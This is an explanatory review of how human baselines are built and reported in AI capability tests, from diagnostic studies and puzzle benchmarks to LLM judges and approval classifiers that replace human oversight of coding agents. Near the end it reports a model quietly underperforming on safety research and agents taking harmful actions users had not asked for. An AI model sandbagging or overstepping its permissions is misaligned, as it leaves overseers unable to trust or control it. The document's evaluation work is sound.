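Microsoft's cases are simulations built from case files. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science* in April 2026, includes a test based on the records of 76 real emergency patients. Doctors and OpenAI's o1 each gave a second opinion from the written record at triage, the first assessment on arrival, when little is known about the patient. The doctors gave the exact diagnosis or one close to it 55.3% of the time, and o1 did so 67.1% of the time. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists the results of this and similar studies.

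o1 was right about 51 patients and the doctors about 42, a lead of 9 patients, or 12 points. Because both sides judged the same patients, the margin of error depends on how often they disagreed. If the scores came from separate groups of patients, it would be about 15 points either way, more than the lead. Luck is an unlikely explanation if o1 was right about 9 patients whom the doctors got wrong and the reverse never happened, but it remains plausible if o1 was right in 17 disagreements and the doctors in 8.

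The same paper reports much larger leads for o1 on prepared cases. In a test of how to manage patients' care, o1 scored 89% and doctors 34%. These tests measure different skills from the triage test, so we can't attribute the smaller lead at triage entirely to the use of real records. But real notes are untidy and incomplete, so results from prepared cases may not carry over to them.

Both o1 and the doctors also worked from text alone. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that clinicians normally rely on images, sounds and a patient's body language as well. A doctor who reads "abdominal pain" in a note knows less than one who can also see that the patient is grey and sweating. The test may therefore underestimate doctors at the bedside. It may also underestimate current AI systems, since o1 dates from 2024.

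### Doctors in an unfamiliar text chat

Google's studies of AMIE, an AI system trained to hold medical conversations, included live patients, but they were actors. Each actor had a typed conversation with either AMIE or a primary care doctor, without knowing which. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises three of the trials:

- In 159 scenarios that Tu and colleagues published in 2025, AMIE's first choice of diagnosis was right 78% of the time and the doctors' 66%.
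- Saab and colleagues (2026) let the actors share skin photographs, heart tracings and medical documents. The right diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 80% of cases and among the doctors' top three in 68%.
- Liévin and colleagues (2026) followed patients over several visits and allowed the use of clinical guidelines. Raters found 95% of AMIE's plans for the first visit appropriate, compared with 72% of the doctors' plans.

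Typed chat was unfamiliar to the doctors and deprived them of the physical examination, the patient's tone of voice and, in the third trial, the medical chart, while AMIE was built for it. The trials compared one chat with another, so they can't show how many points the doctors lost by using it. AMIE led by about 12 points in the first two trials, and that lead would disappear if doctors gained as much from seeing the patient. To erase its 23-point lead in the third trial, they would have to gain nearly twice as much.

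These results are good evidence about a service in which patients type to whoever is on duty, but weaker evidence about visits to a doctor's office.

Researchers have started to work with real patients. In October 2026, according to DoNews, Google and Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported on 98 patients who chatted by text with AMIE from home before an appointment. A doctor supervised each conversation live, and the doctor who saw the patient could read it beforehand. The study tested whether this arrangement was workable, not which side diagnosed better.

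Microsoft plans to work with the same hospital on a study that would address several of the objections to its earlier tests. Patients would get their usual care, including advice from specialists, and those who agree would also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers would compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Microsoft has not given a start date.

### Doctors who gained little from a better model

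So far, researchers have elicited the AI system's answers, but in practice a doctor or patient does it, and may do it badly. In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work on six written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment showed that a good model can give trained users almost no benefit. Two other studies from the same period found larger gains. The last column shows how much of the gap between unassisted doctors and the model alone closed when doctors used the model.

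| Study | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | about a tenth |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025), diagnosis | 44% | 52% | 59% | about half |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), managing care | 36% | 43% | 44% | about nine-tenths |

In the first study, the model scored 92% when researchers wrote the prompt and gave it a complete, tidy case description. Doctors using the model scored 76%. A doctor who simply copied the model's answers would have scored about 92%, so the pair had an elicitation gap of at least 16 points. The doctors may have asked poor questions, or they may have disbelieved good answers. The scores alone can't distinguish between these causes, which need different remedies. Training doctors to use the model would help with the first, while the second requires a way for them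 to tell when the model is right.

Copying would also be harder on a hospital ward than in the experiment. Someone had already examined the patients, picked out the relevant facts and written them up for GPT-4, so the model's 92% partly depends on human judgment that the study did not score. A doctor on a ward has to do this preparation before the model can help.

### Members of the public who used chatbots

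The largest loss appeared among people without medical training. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would.

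When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone were right about what to do in 56.3% of cases, and their users in fewer than 44.2%. The chatbot users did no better than the control group on either question.

Users often left out important details and didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions. These losses multiply. As a hypothetical example, if users mention the key symptoms 75% of the time, the model names the right condition in 90% of those cases, and users then choose it half the time, the final answer is right in only about 34% of cases (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5).

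The 94.9% is therefore a fair measure of what the models knew, but we can't infer much from it about what a worried person would learn from them. Users were only partly to blame for the loss. A good doctor doesn't expect patients to know which symptoms matter and asks about the ones they leave out, so a chatbot that answers a vague message without asking anything has done part of the job badly.

The experiment may also have under-elicited the participants. They were reading about someone else's symptoms, and a person with real chest pain knows more about it and has a stronger reason to be careful. The three models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The experiment shows how far a model's own score can be from its users' score, but not how large the difference is today.

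MAI-DxO and AMIE do ask questions, which may explain part of their success, but the patients in their tests were unusually helpful. Microsoft's gatekeeper answers every clear question truthfully and in clinical language. In one of its cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The o3 model on its own missed this possibility and ordered a brain scan, while MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer and the simulated patient admitted it at once. A real patient might have lied, and the test did not measure the skill some doctors have at getting the truth from someone who is ashamed, frightened or confused.

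The studies also scored different answers. Google scored the diagnosis AMIE gave, while Bean and colleagues scored what the user believed at the end. If a chatbot correctly suggests a possible blood clot but the user decides it is a pulled muscle and stays at home, that is a success under Google's method and a failure under Bean and colleagues' method.

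## How sound are the human baselines in AI capability tests?

Many human baselines are too weak to support a claim that AI has matched or passed people. The medical studies at least recruited doctors for the purpose and described how they worked. Other capability tests often take their human score from a small or unusual group, give few details about the conditions, or have no human score at all.

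Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of general-purpose AI models. They wrote a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline, drawing on how psychologists, economists and political scientists compare groups of people. They applied it to the studies and found that most of the comparisons weren't very trustworthy. Many studies had too few participants, and in others people and models were in effect doing different tasks. Romero and colleagues note that reviews of this kind also found convenience samples and scores without a margin of error.

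*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 reports that introduced tests with questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The studies may still have been careful, but readers can't check. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's.

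Kang and colleagues also measured how much the conditions matter. They showed 960 questions from ten existing tests to 100 people online, with two possible answers to each question.

| | Question shown only after the image | Question also shown before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Image shown for as long as the person wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of 20 models, 13 beat people who glimpsed the image before seeing the question, but only 6 beat people who knew the question and took their time. Few testers would handicap people as severely as the first condition did, so the drop from 13 to 6 probably exaggerates the error in published comparisons. Whether to show the image or the question first is a more ordinary choice, and it changed the score by 5 points when people had unlimited time.

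Even the best condition may not have elicited people's full ability. On V\*, a test about small details in large images, participants scored at most 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The published human score is 98.95%, but it covers the whole test in its original format, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Kang and colleagues also did not let participants zoom in. People who could zoom in might overtake some of the six models.

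### Who are the people behind the 100%?

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzles in which an unstated rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The test-taker works out the rule from a few examples and applies it to one or more new grids. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists the human score as 100%, but nobody is known to have solved every task.

For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 members of the public on a large pool of puzzles and kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two tries. As with ARC-AGI-3, the human score of 100% therefore results from how they chose the puzzles and doesn't describe the average person.

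Several other figures describe the same testing sessions:

| Human score | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of the final tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Share of attempts that succeeded, grouped by task, after selection |
| 66% | Share of attempts at individual test grids that succeeded, after selection |
| 62% | 8,277 successes in 13,405 attempts at individual test grids, including grids that ARC Prize later dropped |
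| About 53% | 4.8 solvers per task divided by nine people who tried it, for the 120 tasks behind the leaderboard |

The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* is the source of the last figure, 53%. It divides the average number of solvers per task, 4.8 according to a chart in the paper, by nine, because ARC Prize stated that nine or ten people tried each task on average. Dividing by ten gives 48%. But that average may not apply to these 120 tasks, and if only seven people on average tried each one, the success rate would be 69%. The 75% may be too high, because the post's author suspects that it includes many easier training puzzles. The typical participant's score on the leaderboard tasks was therefore probably well below 75%, and nearer 53% if the author's numbers are right.

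The participants could probably have done better. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved, so they could earn more by skipping a hard puzzle than by persisting with it. Chollet and colleagues also counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt. A participant who solved 20 puzzles and skipped another 20 after ten seconds each would have a success rate of 50%, even if they could have solved most of the rest with more time.

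The forum author also wondered whether some puzzles have several equally good answers, and predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Puzzles with arbitrary answers are therefore probably rare, and most human failures must have other causes. The model is far ahead of the average participant by every figure in the table except the 100%. We don't know how it compares with a patient person who has a week for the 120 tasks.

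Expert baselines also depend on who the testers recruit. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores and found two for specialists on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One group, who held or were studying for doctorates in the subject, scored 81.2%. Another group, PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI, scored 69.7%. A model that scored 75% would be above expert level if compared with the second group but below it if compared with the first.

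### Eight teams against one model

The mathematics test FrontierMath has questions ranging from undergraduate level to problems that are hard even for the world's best mathematicians. To find a human baseline, Epoch AI held a contest for about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists (*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, 2025). They formed eight teams and had 4.5 hours to solve 23 questions, with internet access but no generative AI.

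| | Questions solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini, medium reasoning effort | 5 | 22% |
| All teams combined | 8 | 35% |

The combined score counts a question as solved if any team solved it. If each team's successes had been independent of the others', the eight teams would have scored about 81% combined. They scored 35%, so they mostly solved the same questions, but pooling their answers still put people ahead of the model.

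Epoch AI considers the average team score too low as a baseline, because no team had specialists in all four advanced fields, and the combined score too high, because it gives people eight tries and the model one. It estimates that a fair human baseline for this contest is 20% to 30%. The model scored 22%, which is within that range and less than one question ahead of the average team, so the contest doesn't show which side was better.

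The rules may also have lowered the human scores. Harder questions earned two points, easier ones earned one, and teams got a bonus for covering more fields. A team trying to win the prize money was therefore not simply trying to solve as many questions as possible. Epoch AI also thinks more time could have raised the scores substantially.

Epoch AI also tried to estimate a human score for the full test, which has a different mix of easy and hard questions. Reweighting the contest results gave 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams combined. The same method gave o4-mini 37%, but the model had scored 19% on the full test, so the adjusted human scores may be just as far off.

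These uncertainties can disappear when other researchers reuse the number. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists the 35% as the score of a "Committee of Domain Experts". The teams were competing, however, and about half of the members of most teams were undergraduates. A real committee could share ideas, which might raise its score, but it would also have to decide which of several answers was right. (o4-mini is long out of date, so the contest says little about how people compare with AI today.)

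### How long people work and what they already know

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, released RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The AI systems of the time did better than people when both had little time, but people did better when both had a lot. *PaperBench* (2025) reports the same pattern when the task was to reproduce the results of AI research papers. OpenAI's o1 led at first, but people were ahead after 24 hours. The people's scores rose slowly in the first hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper.

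Those results are now out of date. On RE-Bench, METR counts an AI run as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives Claude Opus 4.5 a success rate of 62% and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, 97%. The people were allowed to use AI tools, so the threshold may be higher than unaided people would have set. But the threshold doesn't cover the longer time budgets that had favoured people.

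Testing at a single budget is enough only if further spending would hardly change the scores, as METR (2026) points out. For other tasks, METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) proposes finding the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. METR tried this on a public challenge to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder, AI was more cost-effective only up to a few thousand dollars, while people had put in work worth an estimated $250,000. The newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so this result is also out of date.

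#### Contractors and maintainers

METR's best-known measure also depends on human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes skilled professionals, whom METR hires as contractors.

These contractors know the field but not the particular project. Kwa and colleagues gave some of them real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's work still needed changes.

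If these ratios held in general, a model with a two-hour horizon could do tasks that take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. This range is rough because the experiment covered only a handful of problems. The models' success rates fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. METR advises readers to compare a time horizon with the work of a new employee or a freelancer.

Kwa and colleagues also timed only successful attempts, which works against the models. If one contractor finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, it counts as a two-hour task, and a model that completes it gets too little credit. Failures were common on the long tasks. When Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' time horizon in the same way as a model's, it was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure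 too low because the payment scheme made it profitable for contractors to guess or to give up and move on.

These human timings no longer cover the longest tasks that the best models can do. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To measure longer horizons in the same way, METR would have to pay people to work for days or weeks on a single task.

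### The best of several experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) has a stricter human baseline than any of these. It measures how well people and models design AI experiments and learn from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and compared each model's average over six runs with the best expert attempt on each task.

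1. Each expert or model worked on one of eight research problems, such as choosing the best training data for a small language model.
2. The expert or model described an experiment in words, and the same AI coding agent carried it out for everyone.
3. The expert or model read the results and planned the next experiment, until the experiments had used 40 hours of time on one graphics processor.
4. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best result became the human baseline.

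Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours. The experts then worked for a median of 67 hours, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to reaching the best expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. Its final scores were only 14% higher, measured from a simple starting solution. Both figures can be right, because if scores rise slowly near the end of a run, a small lead in score can amount to many hours of computing time. The efficiency figure is more useful to someone who wants results quickly, and the score figure to someone who cares only about final quality.

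The older pattern, in which people overtook AI when given more time, did not reappear. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear evidence that a larger computing budget would have put the experts ahead. On the four tasks for which they plotted scores against cost, Opus 5.5 scored higher at lower cost across the range they observed.

#### Were both sides at their best?

The experts had to learn an unfamiliar system. A monitoring program rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per run, usually for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time, so they were still learning during the test. Rejections used no computing time and no expert ran out of working time, but a practice task might have improved their scores.

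The model may not have been fully elicited either. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to tune its scaffold, and its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. When they made the older Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, although the margin of error includes no gain. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, and they treated the refusal as missing data. Its lead is almost the same (2.25) when everyone is scored on the other seven.

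All eight tasks came with a program that quickly scored each solution, which real research rarely offers. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the program from four tasks, and Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts in the comparison had kept the program, so the lower figure doesn't show that people would outperform the model if neither had it.

#### Does taking the best attempt overcorrect?

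Comparing a model with the best of several people favours the humans even if they are all equally skilled. Suppose experts' scores vary around an average of 60, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of three will score about 68.5 on average, and the best of eight about 74. A model that averages 60 is as good as the typical expert but will appear to trail by about 8.5 or 14 points.

TasteVal had about three attempts per task. Its efficiency measure is stricter still, because at each score level it uses the expert who reached that score with the least computing time. Opus 5.5's result is more convincing because it beat this demanding baseline, but results just below the baseline are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8, with an efficiency of 0.84, fell slightly short of the baseline but may well have been better than a typical expert.

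Whether the correction goes too far depends on why the best attempt was best. If one expert is more skilled and would win again, an employer could hire her and get that performance every time, so her score is a reasonable baseline. If she happened to try a lucky experiment first, an employer couldn't count on her repeating the result. TasteVal can't separate the two explanations because it has only one run from each expert. Testing each expert on several tasks would show whether the same people keep winning.

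An employer could also hire three experts for every problem and keep the best result, but that would cost about $27,000, enough for nearly 100 runs of Opus 5.5. A comparison that keeps the best human attempt for this reason should also keep the best of many model runs, chosen using data that isn't used for the final score.

### Scales for the whole population

Romero and colleagues use the scale described earlier instead of looking for the right group of people. It grades a question by the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. In base 10, each level up means a tenth as many people would succeed.

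The researchers started from tests with known human results, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. A language model rated how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. The researchers then gave a language model the test-takers' success rate, with descriptions of the test-takers and of the world's population, and asked it to estimate the success rate for the world's population. The estimate is meant to allow for age, schooling, language and how much adults forget after leaving school.

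The researchers checked the method by having the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as one age group. The best versions made small errors and mostly ranked the questions correctly by difficulty. But this only tests extrapolation from some test-takers to others. It can't confirm the estimates for people who have never taken such a test, which are the estimates the extrapolation is meant to provide.

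Moderate errors matter little on the logarithmic scale. If the model estimates that 2% of people would succeed and the truth is 1%, the level is 1.7 instead of 2. Very hard questions are a bigger problem. At level 4, only one person in 10,000 succeeds, so a sample of 5,000 people would probably include at most one person who could answer. The method also leaves out questions with pictures, and it has no data on long projects like those in TasteVal.

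The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried another common scale, which places groups of people among AI models according to their scores on existing tests. On technical and scientific tests, average people scored 0.55, specialists 2.54 and GPT-5 2.81. But most groups had only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits, tools and incentives. When the lab included common-sense tests, average people ranked above the specialists because they had mostly taken tests that are easy for people but had been hard for AI, while the specialists had taken difficult science tests. The scale couldn't make up for the missing human scores.

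## What do these comparisons say about replacing human overseers?

The comparisons can justify giving an AI system particular oversight tasks, but they can't settle who should have the final say. An overseer does several jobs, and a person or a model may be good at one and poor at another:

- Rating outputs: a reviewer marks a chatbot's answers as helpful or toxic.
- Approving actions: a programmer allows or blocks a command that a coding agent, a model that works on software by itself, wants to run.
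- Reviewing work: an editor checks a finished report before publication.
- Stopping a system: an operator shuts down a trading program that is losing money.

Accuracy tests measure how often an overseer gets these tasks right. They don't measure authority, which is the right to make the decision, or accountability, which is the duty to answer for it. Suppose an AI system predicts better than a hospital's committee which patients will benefit from a scarce drug. Patients can still question the committee's members, appeal against their decision or campaign to replace them. The system's higher accuracy is a good reason for the committee to consult it, but that accuracy doesn't give patients anyone to hold responsible.

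Even a small decision can involve both accuracy and authority. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model classifier that approves or blocks actions by the company's coding agent in place of the user. In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed change to the code, but that request didn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. A better classifier could predict more accurately what users would allow, but only the user or the owner of the code can give permission.

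A comparison can mislead people about oversight if it under-elicits the human overseers, the AI overseer or the AI system they oversee. It can also mislead them if it prepares either side better than that side will be prepared for real oversight work.

### Replacing people too early

If testers don't draw out people's best judgment, AI may seem ready to replace human overseers before it is. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. In August 2026 the company instead made a classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans.

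An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. If 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user who reads every request and blocks only those five will approve 99.5%. A user who approves 970 of the 1,000 might have blocked all five dangerous requests or none of them.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The full results follow from the totals that Anthropic reports:

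| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

An overseer who blocks everything would catch every dangerous command, so false alarms matter too. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones, so its high score is unlikely to come from blocking nearly everything.

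#### Ability, or the way people are asked?

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. They also answered many harmless requests. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these were different people, but the early group is unlikely to have been three times as skilled. Much of the difference probably came from answering so many requests.

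Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. They seem to pay more attention when they can judge a whole plan. But a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger.

For the testers to match auto mode, better conditions would have to raise their score by 75 points. Even the testers who saw the command early were about 72 points behind. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that auto mode is safer than people who click through hundreds of requests, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who owns the code, sees a few requests a day and knows that some are dangerous.

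Anthropic's engineers similarly call auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company that took 13.6% as the limit of human ability might remove this careful review too, and could then lose a customer database that an attentive engineer would have saved.

In practice, though, an AI overseer would often replace cursory review or none at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with the permission checks turned off. Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety software had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent can work longer without interruption.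 Users also chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from different users or tasks. The experiment avoids the problem of different tasks because both sides judged the same commands.

### Overlooking a useful AI check

A poor test of an AI overseer can hide a check that would have worked. The best evidence comes from AI raters, which researchers often call "LLM judges". Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model can replace people who rate or label data:

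1. At least three people and the model rate the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
3. They calculate f, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and h, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
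4. They test whether f is significantly greater than h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model.
5. They repeat this for each person and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for online workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. Suppose that on 100 items the model does better 15 times, the person does better 20 times and they tie 65 times. Then f is 0.80 and h is 0.85, and the model passes if f exceeds h − ε by a statistically significant margin. If the person is an expert, the threshold is 0.65 and the model passes. If the person is an online worker, the threshold is 0.75, and a lead of 0.05 could easily be luck. The same ratings could therefore justify replacing an expert but not an online worker. This makes sense for labelling restaurant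 reviews, but it would be a poor rule for a safety check, where the harm from a missed danger may far outweigh the savings on the expert's time.

The result also depends on how the researchers prompt the model. In one task, six models rated summaries that experts had also rated. With a plain prompt, none of the models passed. The researchers then added four rated examples to the prompt and repeated the test on small samples. GPT-4o mini succeeded against 77% of the experts on average, up from none, and Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded against 59%. The examples helped the models use the rating scale as the experts did. A company that had tried only the plain prompt would have kept paying experts for every rating, and might have left most of its summaries unchecked because it couldn't afford to have them all read.

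Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their performance in 45% of cases. These models are now old, but newer results also depend on the prompt. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 20 sets of ratings with a revised version of the method. Models passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 47.3% when the researchers counted each model's best prompt. Some of that gain may be luck, because the researchers chose the best prompt on the same items they used for the test. With the best single technique, a majority vote across several prompts, models passed in 41.3%.

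The task mattered more than the prompt. Every text model passed at judging opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging persuasiveness. In the earlier study by Calderon and colleagues, models could replace people in judging the colours of skin lesions but did poorly on their shape. A clinic might therefore give a model only part of a doctor's rating work.

#### Agreement with people is not the same as being right

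Both methods reward a model for agreeing with people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when raters choose between categories, a model that always matches the majority gets the highest possible score. If three reviewers approve a command that leaks private data and the model blocks it, its score goes down. So if an overseer is supposed to catch what people miss, it should be tested on cases with known answers.

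Omar and colleagues had such answers for one set of images, which people labelled correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is reassuring, but people were so accurate on this task that a model that matched their labels would usually be right too.

When people hardly agree with each other, a pass means little. The newer method replaces one person's rating of each item with the model's and checks how much agreement falls. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the model passes if the researchers can show that

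agreement with the model included > H − 0.1 × (1 − H)

where H is the agreement among people alone. If H is 0.6, agreement has to stay above 0.56. But if H is 0.05, the limit is −0.045, and even a model that answers at random can pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the method only when H is at least 0.2. Below that, both the people and the model may be adding little but noise, and the first step is to write clearer instructions for the raters.

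A model can also pass by following the majority and ignoring a minority that disagrees. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the model separately against each group. Someone still has to decide which groups should count, because that choice can't be derived from agreement scores.

### What disagreement among people can hide

Agreement scores can also make a weak AI rater look as good as a person. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows how well the people agreed with one another and how well their majority answer agreed with Claude 3 Sonnet's, both on the same scale from chance to perfect agreement.

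| Items | People with one another | Model with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model makes mistakes on items that all five people found clear, but its high scores on the disputed items hide them, so in the top row it seems to do as well as people. Elangovan and colleagues also show that random answers can look fairly good when people disagree. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a coin flip is certain to match one of them.

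The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The people automatically score 1.00 because that row contains only items on which they agreed. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with the other five sometimes. Elangovan and colleagues also reused prompts that other researchers wrote for GPT-4, so the model may have been poorly elicited. Their advice to report clear and disputed items separately is still sound, because a model that fails on clear cases is a poor overseer even if its average score looks similar to people's.

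The form of the question can lead testers to choose the wrong model. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) objects to forcing raters to pick one answer when several are reasonable. In an invented example, 40 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless and 20 could reasonably be called either. When people have to choose, they call those 20 harmless.

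- Model A also sees that the 20 comments could be either, but calls them toxic when it has to choose. It agrees with people on 80 comments.
- Model B sees nothing wrong with the 20 comments and gets 5 of the clear ones wrong. It agrees with people on 95.

A website wants to remove every comment that someone could reasonably call toxic. If it asks each model for all reasonable answers, model A makes the right decision on all 100 comments and model B on 75. But a tester who compared the models by their forced choices would have picked model B.

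In Guerdan and colleagues' example of toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first of eight models when raters could give more than one answer, but second to last when they had to pick one. In the final version of the paper, covering 11 tasks and nine models, the usual method sometimes chose a model that did up to 31% worse than the one their method chose.

These figures depend on an assumption about how often people who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The existing data contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of values. The results therefore show how badly the usual method can go wrong, not how often it does. Testers can fix the method with little effort by adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions, or by collecting both kinds of answer for about 100 items and using them to correct the rest. Whoever uses the ratings can then decide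 what should happen to the borderline comments. A forced choice leaves that decision to the raters, but it belongs to the website that has to answer for its policy.

### Missing a danger in the system being overseen

Overseers also need to know what the AI system they watch can do. Suppose a company requires two engineers to approve an agent's actions if it can break into more than 20% of a set of practice computers. The agent breaks into 12% without tools and 35% with them. If the testers leave out the tools, the company will assign one engineer instead of two, and that engineer could miss a real attack that the second would have stopped.

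Models can also lower their own scores, as GPT-6 Astra did when it quietly completed less of the work OpenAI described as safety research. A monitor that missed this in a test could miss it in use.

Testing the AI system alone can also hide a danger. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that tests of whether AI could help someone build a weapon or spread false information are tests of a person and an AI system working together, and that looking at the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. Simple arithmetic supports this when the user is skilled. If an attack has ten steps and the model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, independently, it completes the attack in 35% of attempts. If a person can fix half of the failed steps, the success rate rises to 60%.

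Unskilled users can make a model's results worse. Members of the public who asked chatbots about medical problems, for example, did far worse than the chatbots did alone. Testers who need an upper limit on the danger should therefore pair the model with the most capable user they can reasonably expect, not with an average volunteer.

### Preparing for the test instead of the job

An overseer can also do better in a test than it will in practice, because the testers prepared it so well or chose cases that suited it. An early version of Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The two sets contained different kinds of danger, so the difference may not be due to the first set being artificial. But a company that relied on the artificial test would expect 57 misses in every 1,000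 dangerous actions, and would get about 170 if its agent's mistakes resembled the real cases.

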